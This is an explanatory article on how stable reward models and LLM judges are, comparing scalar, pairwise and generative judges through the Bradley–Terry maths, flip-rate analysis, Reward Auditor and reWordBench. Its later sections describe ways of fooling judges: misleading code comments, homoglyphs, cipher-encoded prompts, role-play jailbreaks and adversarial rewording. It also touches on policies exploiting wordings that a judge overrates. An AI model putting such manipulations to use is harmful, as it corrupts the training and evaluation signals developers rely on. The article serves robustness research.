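# Scalar, Pairwise and Generative Reward Models: How Stable Their Judgements Are When the Input Changes

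## The three kinds of judge and how they work

A reward model judges how good a response is. Developers of language models use reward models to train other models, pick the best of several outputs and rank finished systems. A scalar reward model gives each response a number. A pairwise judge compares two responses and picks the better one. A generative judge is a language model that writes its verdict as text, sometimes after a written critique. A generative judge can also be pairwise, and this overlap causes much of the confusion in comparisons between the kinds.

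Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text. Getting it to answer requests well takes a further stage of training, which needs a way to judge answers. A program can check a sum or run code, but nobody has a formula for a good letter of condolence. People can say which of two letters they prefer, though, and *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such preferences. Labellers compare pairs of responses, developers train a reward model to predict their choices, and the reward model then scores far more responses than any group of labellers could.

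In reinforcement learning, the language model in training (the policy) writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The policy therefore moves towards whatever the judge scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake. Best-of-N selection does not change the weights. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) adds data filtering, in which the judge's scores determine which examples go into a later training set. Leaderboards also depend on judges. MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, uses a language model instead of human raters to grade conversations, so an unstable judge can change which chatbot ranks first.

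### From preference pairs to a score

Most scalar reward models learn from triples of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The labeller supplies a choice and no number, so the training procedure needs a rule that ties numbers to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response A to a prompt a score s(A) and assumes that

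P(A beats B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(s(A)) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))),

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Training looks for the weights that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a loss to minimise. Each pair then contributes

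loss = log(1 + exp(s(rejected) − s(chosen))).

Suppose the model scores the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. With equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the two scores are swapped, the gap is −1.5 and the loss rises to 1.70. Training widens the gap, and its effect is strongest on pairs the model ranks wrongly, because the steepness of the loss is one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the last.

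The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores turns 2.0 and 0.5 into 102.0 and 100.5, but the gap is still 1.5, the probability still 0.82 and the loss still 0.20. The same is true of any constant, even one that differs from prompt to prompt, so training on pairs never fixes where zero lies. If a poem gets a 5 and a recipe gets a 3, that is no evidence that the poem answers its prompt better than the recipe answers its own. This is a problem for fixed cut-offs, such as a rule that discards every training example with a score below zero, but not for best-of-N selection or for group-relative training, which subtracts the average reward for each prompt. Some scalar models instead learn by regression from ratings of single responses, often on a five-point scale, and the rating scale fixes where their zero lies.

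### One question, two answers

The developer Skywork illustrates its scalar reward models with a school arithmetic problem. Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 to Mark, buys 1 more, and splits the apples equally among herself and her 2 siblings. How many does each person get? Answer A calculates that Jane has 9 apples to split, divides by three and gets 3 each. Answer B also reaches 9 but divides by two, gets 4.5, and concludes that each person gets 4.

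A scalar reward model begins as an ordinary language model, which turns the text so far into a long list of numbers called the hidden representation. A final layer converts that list into a score for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with one that has a single output, the reward. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) write the reward as an inner product, which multiplies each entry of the hidden representation by a learned weight and adds up the products.

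Skywork trained one such model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 80,000 preference pairs. It scores the question with answer A at 13.6875 and, in a separate run, the question with answer B at −9.1875. Each run includes only one answer, and repeating it gives the same score because nothing in the calculation is random. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 22.875 means that the chance of a labeller preferring B is about one in nine billion, but 80,000 comparisons can hardly support that much certainty. A larger model that Skywork trained on the same data, from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, gives scores of 0.5625 and −8.5. The order is the same, but A's score is much lower, so the gap is only about 9.

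Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, built a pairwise comparator called PairRanker because they expected scoring answers one at a time to miss small differences between good ones. PairRanker takes the question, the first answer and the second answer as a single string, with a marker token before each part. Its attention layers can relate any word in one answer to any word in the other. The network then joins its representation of the question's marker to that of each answer's marker, and a small final network converts each joined pair into a score. The difference between the two scores is PairRanker's confidence that the first answer is better. For more than two answers, Jiang and colleagues run PairRanker on every pair and add up each answer's score differences.

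PairRM, the version that LLM-Blender released for general use, has 400 million parameters. In the apples example, it takes the question and both answers together and outputs a score for each answer. If the scores were 1.8 for A and −0.7 for B (invented figures), the confidence in A would be the difference, 2.5. The 1.8 would have no meaning outside this pairing, because comparing A with a different answer could change A's score. The order of the answers in the input can also affect the result, so Jiang and colleagues shuffled it during training.

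A generative judge keeps the language model's original final layer and produces text. In the simplest form, the model is given a question and two answers and instructed to reply with the letter of the better one. Skywork prompts its Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B this way with the apples question, and the expected output is "A". The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the ratio between the probabilities of "A" and "B" measures how strongly it favours one answer. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the absolute value of the logarithm of that ratio as a confidence score. With the open model Qwen3-14B, they found that high-confidence verdicts were right much more often than low-confidence ones. A developer can also get a reward for a single response by asking the model whether the response is good and using the probability of "Yes" as the score.

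The judge can also write a critique first. It then generates the critique token by token, and the probability of each verdict depends on the question, the answers and everything in the critique:

P(critique and verdict) = P(critique) × P(verdict, given the critique).

If a generative reward model samples tokens according to their probabilities, a second run can produce a different critique, which can lead to a different verdict. If it always takes the most probable token, the run is in principle repeatable.

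Skywork-Critic can also rate answers separately, with a written assessment and a grade from 1 to 5. Its critique of answer A lists no faults and ends in a 5. Its critique of answer B identifies the mistake (the apples should be divided among three people, but the answer divides by two) and still ends in a 4. The example shows how coarse a written grade can be, since a wrong answer to a sum is graded only one point below a perfect one. Skywork warns that single ratings may be a weak point of the model, because it has only a few hundred human-labelled training examples, all in Chinese.

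Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy then defines an implicit reward for any response, β × log(π(response) / π₀(response)). Here π is the probability that the trained policy assigns to the response, π₀ is the probability under the model before training, and β is a fixed constant. The full formula has one more term, which depends only on the prompt and so cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

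### Two choices behind three names

Zhu and colleagues begin with a common contrast in the field, between a scalar reward model that scores each response separately and a generative judge that is given both responses. These judges differ both in their output, which is a number or text, and in how many responses they take at once. If the generative judge turned out steadier under some change of wording, we could not tell from this comparison which difference was responsible. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, separate the two choices. This gives four combinations, and the table places the judges from the apples example in them.

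| Output | One response at a time | Two responses together |
|---|---|---|
| Number from an added layer | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2: 13.69 for A, −9.19 for B | PairRM: two scores that have meaning only relative to each other |
| Text | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B with a rating prompt: 5 for A, 4 for B | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B with a comparison prompt: "A" |

The bottom row lists the same model twice because the number of responses a generative judge evaluates is set in the prompt and is easy to change. For the models in the top row, that number is part of the architecture.

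Some judges combine features of more than one kind. CLoud (2024) writes a critique and then passes it to an added layer that outputs a number. Liu and colleagues call this kind semi-scalar, and they use the same term for the token-probability method. Their own judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes principles for judging the question at hand, then a critique, then a score from 1 to 10 for each response. They call it pointwise because every response gets its own score, although its input often contains all the responses at once.

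The term "pointwise" also varies in scope. Jiang and colleagues used it in 2023 for methods that score each candidate alone, including the trained scalar reward model that OpenAI built for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In much of the literature, however, a pointwise judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to give a grade. Studies that compare this kind of judge with a pairwise one are comparing two ways of prompting a language model, so their findings about which is steadier may not hold for a trained scalar reward model.

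A prompted scorer and a trained scalar model are likely to behave differently. The prompted scorer chooses from a handful of whole numbers, so two responses of different quality can easily tie, and a small change in the input either leaves the grade the same or moves it by a full step. The trained scalar model scores on a much finer scale, so it rarely produces a tie, but almost any edit will shift its score a little. It has also learned to rank responses by training on many thousands of comparisons, whereas a general-purpose model with a grading prompt may have had no such training.

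### RewardBench and what accuracy can settle

The standard accuracy test for reward models is RewardBench. Lambert and colleagues assembled 2,985 prompts, each with two responses, and people verified which was better. Of these prompts, 358 are ordinary chat, 456 are chat with trick questions or near-miss answers, 740 concern safety and 1,431 concern mathematics and code. The worse response often fails for a small but checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge scores the better response higher, so guessing gets 50%. On earlier test sets, accuracy could reach only 60 to 70% in practice, because the people who labelled them disagreed with one another.

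RewardBench scores rose quickly. The best open model in the original 2024 results reached 89.0%, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 97.8% for an 8-billion-parameter scalar model. Leaked test questions were a concern, and Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from its earlier training set because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model it trained on the cleaned data still scored 93.1%, slightly above its predecessor's 92.5%.

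Malik and colleagues built a harder test, RewardBench 2, because the top scores on the original RewardBench were so close together. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most of the test, the judge must find the one right response among four, so guessing gets 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 96.4% on the old test and 84.1% on the new one. Malik and colleagues tested each generative judge in two ways, having it pick the best of the four responses or rate each one separately, and reported the higher score, so a generative judge's rank may reflect either method.

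Most published comparisons also involve judges that differ in size and training data. Liu and colleagues largely avoided this problem by training several kinds of judge from the same model, Gemma-2-27B, on as much of the same data as each format allowed. The last column shows the average score across RewardBench and three other sets of preference tests.

| Judge | Input | Output | RewardBench (%) | Average of four (%) |
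|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | one response | number | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-PairRM-27B | two responses | number | 87.1 | 69.0 |
| CLoud-Gemma-2-27B | one response | critique, then number | 82.0 | 68.7 |
| LLM-as-a-Judge | two responses | text | 83.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | one or more responses | text with a score for each | 86.0 | 69.9 |

The pairwise comparator beats the scalar model by 5.4 points on RewardBench. Its average lead across all four tests is only 0.4 points, because the scalar model does better on two of the other three. The judges' averages differ by at most 2.1 points, and Liu and colleagues designed the judge with the highest average. When the base model is held fixed, accuracy therefore gives only weak grounds for choosing one kind of judge over another.

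High accuracy does not guarantee a good training signal either. In late 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported a negative correlation, among top models, between the *RewardBench* score and the performance of the policy after RLHF. RewardBench also tests each pair of responses in only one wording, so a judge could score 95% on it and still reverse many of its verdicts after a paraphrase.

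## What it means for a judgement to be stable

A judge is stable if its verdicts stay the same when something irrelevant changes. Researchers use "consistency", "robustness" and "reliability" for several different kinds of stability. A judge can have one kind without the others, so five properties need separate names.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same input gives the same verdict on every run. |
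| Order consistency | A pairwise judge picks the same response when the two swap places. |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. |
| Invariance to meaning-preserving edits | The verdict survives a change of wording or format that leaves the meaning alone. |
| Accuracy | The verdict agrees with a trusted label. |

The first four compare a judge's verdicts with one another. Only accuracy compares them with anything outside the judge.

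Repeatability is mainly a concern for generative judges, which may sample their text. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, GPT-4o Mini graded 200 examples per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for its average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, roughly the usual gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. Running the judge again could therefore swap two neighbours.

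Repeatability on the same input is separate from stability when the input changes. A judge that always picks the response shown first is perfectly repeatable, but it reverses its choice whenever the two responses are swapped. A scalar reward model also gives the same score each time it is run on the same input, but it can score a paraphrase differently. A judge that samples its verdicts can vary between runs even when changes to the input have no effect on it. Suppose such a judge picks response A with a probability of 70%, regardless of wording or order. An experimenter who ran it once on each of two wordings would record a flip (a reversal of which response the judge prefers) 42% of the time and might blame the paraphrase. Tests of sampling judges therefore need a baseline of repeated runs on an unchanged input.

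A pairwise judge can also be order-consistent without being transitive, and vice versa. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, whichever response comes first, it is order-consistent, but its preferences don't produce a ranking of the three. The judge that always picks the first response is not order-consistent, yet its preferences are transitive if it is always given the responses in alphabetical order. It then ranks A above B and B above C, and A above C, solely because of the order in which they are presented.

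A judgement can be stable without being accurate. A judge that always prefers the longer answer is repeatable, order-consistent and transitive, and it is invariant to any edit that leaves the longer answer longer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that the shorter response is correct in 59.7% of RewardBench pairs, so this judge would be right at most 40.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Statistics from psychological testing do not solve this problem. The reliability coefficient α need not rank judges by accuracy, because errors that cluster together can raise it (*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, 2026).

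### Which edits should leave the verdict alone

Many experiments use ranking-preserving edits, a looser category than meaning-preserving edits. These edits may change the quality of the responses but should not change which one is better. For example, adding typos to both responses makes both worse but gives no reason to reverse their order.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) counts a flip in a model's preference as instability only if people would prefer the same response before and after the edit. Some of the edits in its experiments may not meet this condition. One adds "This answer contains biased or unreliable information. Handle carefully." to the better response and a line of praise to the worse one. A reader who took the warning seriously could reasonably come to prefer the other response.

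Whether an edit should matter also depends on what the judge is grading. Chen and colleagues give the example of a change of register, which matters if the judge is grading tone but not if it is grading whether a claim fits its evidence. The size of an edit doesn't show whether it should matter, since changing "some" to "all" can reverse the correct verdict, while completely rewriting a paragraph may not change it.

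A judge that ignores the text and gives every input the same grade is perfectly invariant. Chen and colleagues therefore pair invariance with sensitivity, the share of cases in which the verdict changes after an edit that should change it. They prove that a judge can have any combination of the two, so a high value of one is no evidence about the other.

Chen and colleagues tested seven language models as judges of whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They edited the scope and strength of claims such as "The method may improve performance in this basin". A scope edit extends this claim to all basins, and a strength edit changes "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves". Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. The judges gave graded verdicts, and the researchers set the cut-offs so that they could compare the judges at similar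 levels of invariance. At an invariance of 0.945, the judges kept nearly all their verdicts under harmless edits, but their sensitivity was only 0.319, so they also kept about two thirds of the verdicts that should have changed. All seven missed changes of strength more often than changes of scope.

### Margins and flips

A scalar reward model is order-consistent and transitive by construction, as long as the wording stays fixed. It scores each response in a separate run, so the order of the responses cannot affect the scores, and ranking by score cannot produce a cycle. Suppose it scores responses A, B and C at 2.0, 1.6 and 0.3. After someone paraphrases all three, the scores become 1.5, 1.7 and 0.4. The new ranking is still transitive, but B now ranks above A.

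How easily this happens depends on the margin, the gap between two scores before any edit. Suppose A leads B by a margin d, and an edit adds a random shift to each score. Suppose also that the two shifts are independent and come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. After the edit, A's lead is

d + (shift of A − shift of B).

The variances of independent shifts add up, so the difference in brackets has a standard deviation of s√2. The verdict flips if that difference is below −d, and the probability of this is

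P(flip) = Φ(−d / (s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With s = 0.5, a pair with a margin of 1 flips about 8% of the time, and a pair with a margin of 0.2 flips about 39% of the time. At a margin of 2 the figure is 0.2%.

How often a verdict flips depends only on the ratio of the margin d to the noise s. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten makes both its margins and its noise ten times larger, so the same verdicts flip. A large margin on its own is therefore weak evidence of stability. On the apples question, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model had a much larger margin than its 27-billion-parameter model, but we can't tell which verdict is more stable without knowing how far an edit moves each model's scores.

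The formula also implies that a flip rate depends partly on the test set. Two studies of the same judge can report very different rates because one used pairs with obvious mistakes and the other used near-ties. Flips between near-ties also do less harm, provided a small score gap means a small difference in quality. Similar reasoning applies to a generative judge that answers with a letter, with the log-ratio of its letter probabilities replacing the score gap.

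The two shifts may also be correlated. If their correlation is ρ, their difference has a standard deviation of s√(2(1 − ρ)). With s = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, the chance of a flip at a margin of 0.2 is 19%, compared with 39% for independent shifts, and at a margin of 1 it is practically zero. With ρ = 1, both scores move by the same amount, so the verdict never flips, even if both drop by five points. A fixed cut-off for filtering training data would still give different results after such a drop.

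An edit can also shift scores consistently in one direction. Suppose adding headings raises a response's score by 0.5 on average. If both responses get headings, the average increases cancel. If only the worse response gets them, the expected margin falls by 0.5 and only one score has noise. With s = 0.5, the chance of a flip is then 16% at a margin of 1 and 73% at a margin of 0.2.

### Where the edit falls

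An edit can fall in five places, and they affect the scores in different ways.

| Place | Example | Effect on a scalar reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A typo in the question | Both scores can move, probably in part together |
| Both responses | A paraphrase of each | Each score moves by its own amount |
| One response | Headings in the worse answer | One score moves, and any bias counts in full |
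| The judge's own instructions | A reworded grading prompt | None, if the model takes no instructions |
| Presentation order | The second answer comes first | None, because each run includes one answer |

A low flip rate under one kind of input change is poor evidence of a low flip rate under another. A scalar model could keep nearly all its verdicts when users rephrase their questions, because both responses' scores rise and fall together, and still flip often when only one response is reformatted. Prompt edits are harder to interpret because the prompt also sets the standard for a good response. A paraphrase that turns "explain" into "explain briefly" may change which response is better.

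The last two rows matter when comparing kinds of judge. An ordinary scalar model automatically passes any test of presentation order, so passing doesn't show how it reacts to a paraphrase. A generative pairwise judge can fail in all five places. Comparing the two kinds only where both can fail leaves out some of the generative judge's weaknesses, but including all five places credits the scalar model with passing tests it cannot fail.

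### How to count the damage

The simplest measure of stability is the drop in accuracy after an edit, which *reWordBench* (2025) uses. It can understate how many verdicts changed, because flips from wrong to correct offset flips from correct to wrong. Suppose a judge's accuracy on 100 pairs falls from 90% to 80%. If the edit corrected none of the judge's ten original mistakes, ten verdicts flipped. If it corrected all ten, the judge must have lost 20 correct verdicts, so 30 flipped. The 10-point drop is therefore compatible with a flip rate anywhere from 10% to 30%. Even if accuracy had stayed at 90%, up to 20% of the verdicts could have flipped.

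The flip rate is the share of verdicts that reverse when the input is edited. Some studies count every verdict, while others count only those that were correct before the edit. Studies also differ in how they choose the edit. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* measures something close to a worst case. A program finds the words in each response that most influence the score, GPT-4o rewrites them with instructions to keep the meaning, and the process repeats until the verdict flips or 15 rounds have passed. Across four scalar models (one of them deliberately poisoned) and two datasets, this search reversed between 28% and 64% of the initially correct verdicts. An ordinary paraphrase, chosen without looking at the scores, would probably flip far fewer. The search is more relevant to training, though, because optimising a policy also favours wordings that the judge overrates.

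*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses an identical-ranking rate to compare more than two responses. The judge ranks four responses under three phrasings of the same request, and it passes only if all three rankings match. A judge that ranked at random would pass 0.17% of the time. If each pair of neighbours in the ranking had an 8% chance of swapping under each new phrasing, and the swaps were independent, the judge would pass only about 61% of the time. The identical-ranking rate will therefore make a judge look much less stable than a flip rate would.

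Zhou and Li call their consistency measure "orthogonal to accuracy". Their test keeps the same four responses and changes only the request, and each response is the best one for a request written to suit it. A judge that ignored the request would rank the responses identically every time and score 100% for consistency. Its accuracy would be the same as guessing, 50% on pairs and 25% at picking the best of four.

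Accuracy drops, flip rates and identical-ranking rates all miss changes that don't reverse a preference. If an edit shrinks the margin between two responses' scores from 1.5 to 1.0, the judge's confidence in the better response falls from 0.82 to 0.73 under the Bradley–Terry formula, but its verdict stays the same. If this happens on most pairs, the judge is distinguishing less clearly between better and worse responses, even though few verdicts have flipped yet. Comparing the whole distribution of confidences before and after the edit can detect this.

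### Reward Auditor

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) turns that comparison into a statistical test. For each pair, it computes the judge's confidence in the better response before and after an edit, and subtracts the second from the first. For generative judges, confidence comes from the probabilities of the verdict letters. The test then checks whether confidence has fallen systematically or only by chance.

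If the edit made no difference, the labels "before" and "after" would be interchangeable. Zang and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of each difference at random, recompute the test statistic, and repeat this B times. If c of the random versions give a statistic at least as large as the original, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). With B = 999 and c = 4, it is 0.005. They chose this method because the differences were often far from normally distributed, which makes an ordinary t-test unreliable. They also report an effect size, the average fall in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Ten tests per judge would produce some false alarms, so they use a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

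Five of the ten edits change the prompt by adding quotation marks, spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, or typos. The other five change the responses by substituting synonyms, adding length, applying a Markdown layout, translating the text, or translating it and adding both length and layout. Zang and colleagues applied the edits to RM-Bench, an accuracy test with sections on chat, mathematics, code and safety. They audited 26 judges: 21 scalar models, three generative judges and two DPO models.

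On chat, translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 judges, and synonyms did so for 20. The five prompt edits had less effect, with 15 judges showing a significant loss on at least one. Zang and colleagues write that 21 judges fail on both kinds of edit, but their table supports only 15. Significant losses were much more common on chat than on code, occurring in 107 of the 260 combinations of judge and edit on chat and 16 on code.

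Two of Skywork's models are the same kind of judge and were trained on the same data, but they differ in base model and size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's confidence, in the apples example and beyond, fell significantly under six of the ten chat edits, with effect sizes up to 0.44. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's confidence did not fall significantly under any of them, and its largest effect size was 0.19. The base model and its size can matter a lot even when the output format stays the same.

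There is less evidence on generative judges. Translating chat responses had an effect of between 0.14 and 0.24 on them, smaller than on most scalar models. But two of the three have at least 70 billion parameters, and all three were prompted to ignore language, length and formatting, while the scalar models were given no such instruction. The advantage also disappears on safety questions where the better response is to comply. On those questions, translation had an effect of 1.28 on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 1.12 on Qwen3-8B, among the largest in the set.

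Zang and colleagues also checked whether judges that are weak against prompt edits are weak against response edits. The rank correlation was 0.90 on safety questions that call for a refusal and 0.70 on code, but only 0.47 on chat. On mathematics it was 0.38 and not statistically significant. For chat, testing a judge with typos in the question is therefore a poor substitute for testing it with reworded answers.

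The audit looks only for falls in confidence, so a judge passes even if its confidence jumps after an irrelevant edit. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B became more confident when chat responses got longer (an effect of −0.38) or gained a Markdown layout (−0.49), and neither result counts against it. A judge that can barely tell good responses from bad ones may also pass, because it has little confidence to lose. Some edits change more than they should. In one published example, lengthening a response changes its correct answer from Tuesday to Wednesday, and a good judge should react to that.

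Zang and colleagues then tested whether their risk score predicts training outcomes. They picked five judges with low scores and five with high ones, and used each judge to train two policies from the same Llama-3-8B model. They trained one policy on clean prompts and the other on edited prompts, with its responses steered towards the edited styles. GPT-4o then compared the two policies' answers to 100 prompts. The policy from the edited setting won less often when the judge's risk score was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The change in the judge's accuracy under the edits had a weaker, non-significant correlation of −0.26 with the win rate. The sample of ten judges is small, and choosing them from the two ends of the risk scale favours the risk score over accuracy. The result is still direct evidence that a shift in confidence can reveal a training problem that does not show up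 as a drop in accuracy.

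## Rewording both responses

In March 2025, researchers at Meta and MIT published *reWordBench*, which changes the RewardBench pairs in 28 ways and measures how often a judge still prefers the better answer. The researchers tested seven scalar models and three generative judges on the same changes, so their results are useful for comparing the two kinds, although the judges also differ in size and training.

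### What the test changes

Nine of the 28 changes follow a fixed template meant to guarantee that the meaning stays the same. One puts ten quotation marks on each side of the text, one adds a random web link, and one adds an empty phrase such as "and true is true" five times. Ten more imitate the noise of everyday use, such as typos, a missing word or badly transcribed speech. The last nine target the Python, mathematics and safety questions.

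One RewardBench prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The better answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the worse one lists three animals. The researchers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase the prompt and both answers. The prompt now asks for two species "that inhabit the sea", the better answer becomes "Shark and dolphin", and the worse one still lists three animals, but in a new sentence. A good reward model should still rank the better answer higher.

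In RewardBench's mathematics examples, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". One of the changes swaps the two formats, which misleads a judge that has learned to look for the box but doesn't affect one that checks the mathematics.

Eight of the changes affect only the prompt. Two insert the better answer before or after the prompt, with an instruction to ignore that answer. Two encode the prompt in a simple cipher, and four wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model drop its safety rules. The other 20 change both responses, and most also change the prompt.

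The researchers chose the judges from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard on 2 December 2024. The seven scalar models have between 3 and 27 billion parameters. Of the ten best generative judges, only three were publicly accessible: Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, its 70-billion-parameter version, and Meta's Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B. All three receive both responses together, and the verdict is the letter, "A" or "B", to which the model gives the higher probability. These judges are now two years old, so the exact figures describe an earlier generation of models.

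### Which changes do the damage

Quotation marks, extra spaces around punctuation, usernames and web links lowered no judge's accuracy by more than two percentage points. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more, by 8 to 16 points for six scalar models and by 10 for the 70-billion-parameter Skywork critic. The table shows some of the other changes, with the average drop for each kind and the range across models in brackets. A negative number is a gain.

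| Change | Seven scalar models (points lost) | Three generative judges (points lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading comments in code | 61 (40 to 86) | 56 (35 to 76) |
| The other answer's code appended | 55 (31 to 78) | 34 (17 to 49) |
| Prompt in Rot-2 cipher | 30 (7 to 73) | 18 (15 to 25) |
| Prompt in Rot-13 cipher | 27 (5 to 64) | 12 (9 to 14) |
| Distracting text before the prompt | 20 (3 to 43) | 11 (5 to 14) |
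| Distracting text after the prompt | 12 (−1 to 29) | 9 (6 to 11) |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 10 (−1 to 23) | 12 (5 to 15) |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 5 (−6 to 17) | 4 (2 to 6) |
| Minified code (short names, no spare spaces) | 5 (−3 to 18) | 4 (2 to 9) |

The misleading comments add "# bad" after each line of the correct program and "# good" after each line of the wrong one. The programs run exactly as before, but every judge's accuracy falls sharply, to between 10% and 63%. A milder version, which adds "# bad" to both programs, lowers accuracy by at most 4 points for the generative judges and at most 7 for five of the scalar models. The harm therefore comes mainly from the difference between the labels, as the earlier arithmetic of margins would predict.

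Homoglyphs also hurt both kinds of model. A homoglyph is a character that looks like another, such as the Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin "e". People can't see the substitution, but the model receives different character codes and so different tokens. Six scalar models lost between 20 and 39 points. The two 70-billion-parameter generative judges lost 32 each, as seeing both responses helps little if neither is readable. All eight models ended up between 51% and 63%, not far above guessing.

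Appending code to both responses separates the kinds of reward model more clearly. The researchers appended the wrong program to the correct one, and the correct program to the wrong one. Each original program ends in a return statement, so the added lines never run and the right verdict stays the same. Both responses contain the same two programs in opposite orders. The accuracy of all seven scalar models fell to 50% or less, and that of three of them to between 13% and 21%. A judge that guessed at random would score about 50%, so these three must have usually preferred the response in which the correct program came last. The generative judges scored 49%, 62% and 81%.

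The ciphers also hurt scalar models more than generative judges. Rot-13 shifts each letter of the prompt 13 places along the alphabet, and Rot-2 shifts it two places. Rot-13 is common on the web, so a language model may have learned to read it. Rot-2 tests how much that familiarity helps. Six of the seven scalar models lost at least 19 points under Rot-13, and no generative judge lost more than 14. The other scalar model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, lost only 5 points but had started at 71%. The Rot-2 results are harder to interpret because the published instructions describe a shift of 13 places, but their worked example uses two.

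When distracting text was added before the prompt, scalar models lost 20 points on average and generative judges lost 11, but these averages exaggerate the difference. Three scalar models lost between 28 and 43 points, while the other four lost between 3 and 15, much like the generative judges. The change may also not be entirely neutral, because the prompt tells the reader to ignore a passage that the better response then repeats word for word, which a careful judge might find suspicious.

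The largest failure of a generative judge was on the safety questions. Two of the jailbreaks ask the model to play a role in which it never refuses a request. Refusing is still the better response, but Self-taught-evaluator's accuracy fell from 91% without the jailbreak to 8% and 12% with these two prompts. The weakness seems to depend on the individual model. A generative judge may read the request as text among its own instructions, so that a command aimed at the chatbot also influences the judge, but the two Skywork critics are also generative and neither lost more than 3 points on these prompts. Among the scalar models, internlm2-20b-reward fell from 87% to 32% and 47%, while a 3-billion-parameter model lost at most 2 points.

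### Gains that are also instability

A judge is also unstable if an edit that should not matter raises its accuracy. The clearest case is QRM-Llama3.1-8B, whose accuracy rose from 71% to 83% when the researchers added the empty phrases, and from 70% to 91% when they marked every line of both programs as bad. Neither edit gives any information about which answer is better, yet the second must have changed at least a fifth of the model's verdicts on the Python questions. Gains like these count as negative drops, so they lower the scalar models' average drop and make these models look steadier as a group.

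Five of the scalar models began with accuracies between 87% and 92% on the full set of questions, but QRM began at 71% and Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model at 79%, which is low for models from the top of the leaderboard. *reWordBench* averages over questions differently from RewardBench, but this may not explain such a large difference, and the two models may not have run correctly. Their drops therefore deserve less weight than those of the other five.

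The changes also affected how the models ranked. After 18 of the 28 changes, the scalar model that had been the most accurate of the seven no longer was. Even when a model's verdict stayed the same, its scores often changed a lot. This matters little when the model is only used to pick the better of two answers, but it matters in reinforcement learning, which uses the scores themselves.

### Two Skywork judges of the same size

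The most closely matched models in the test are Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a scalar model, and Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, a generative pairwise judge. The same developer built both from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and their accuracy before the changes is similar. The drops in the table come from unrounded figures, so some differ by a point from the difference between the accuracies shown.

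| Change | Scalar model: accuracy (%) | Drop | Generative critic: accuracy (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other answer's code appended | 93 → 15 | 78 | 97 → 62 | 35 |
| Prompt in Rot-2 | 91 → 60 | 31 | 92 → 77 | 15 |
| Prompt in Rot-13 | 91 → 66 | 25 | 92 → 77 | 14 |
| Answer formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 23 | 95 → 80 | 15 |
| Empty phrases added | 92 → 85 | 7 | 90 → 89 | 1 |
| Distracting text before the prompt | 91 → 82 | 9 | 92 → 79 | 13 |
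| Minified code | 93 → 91 | 2 | 97 → 88 | 9 |
| Misleading comments in code | 93 → 22 | 71 | 97 → 21 | 76 |

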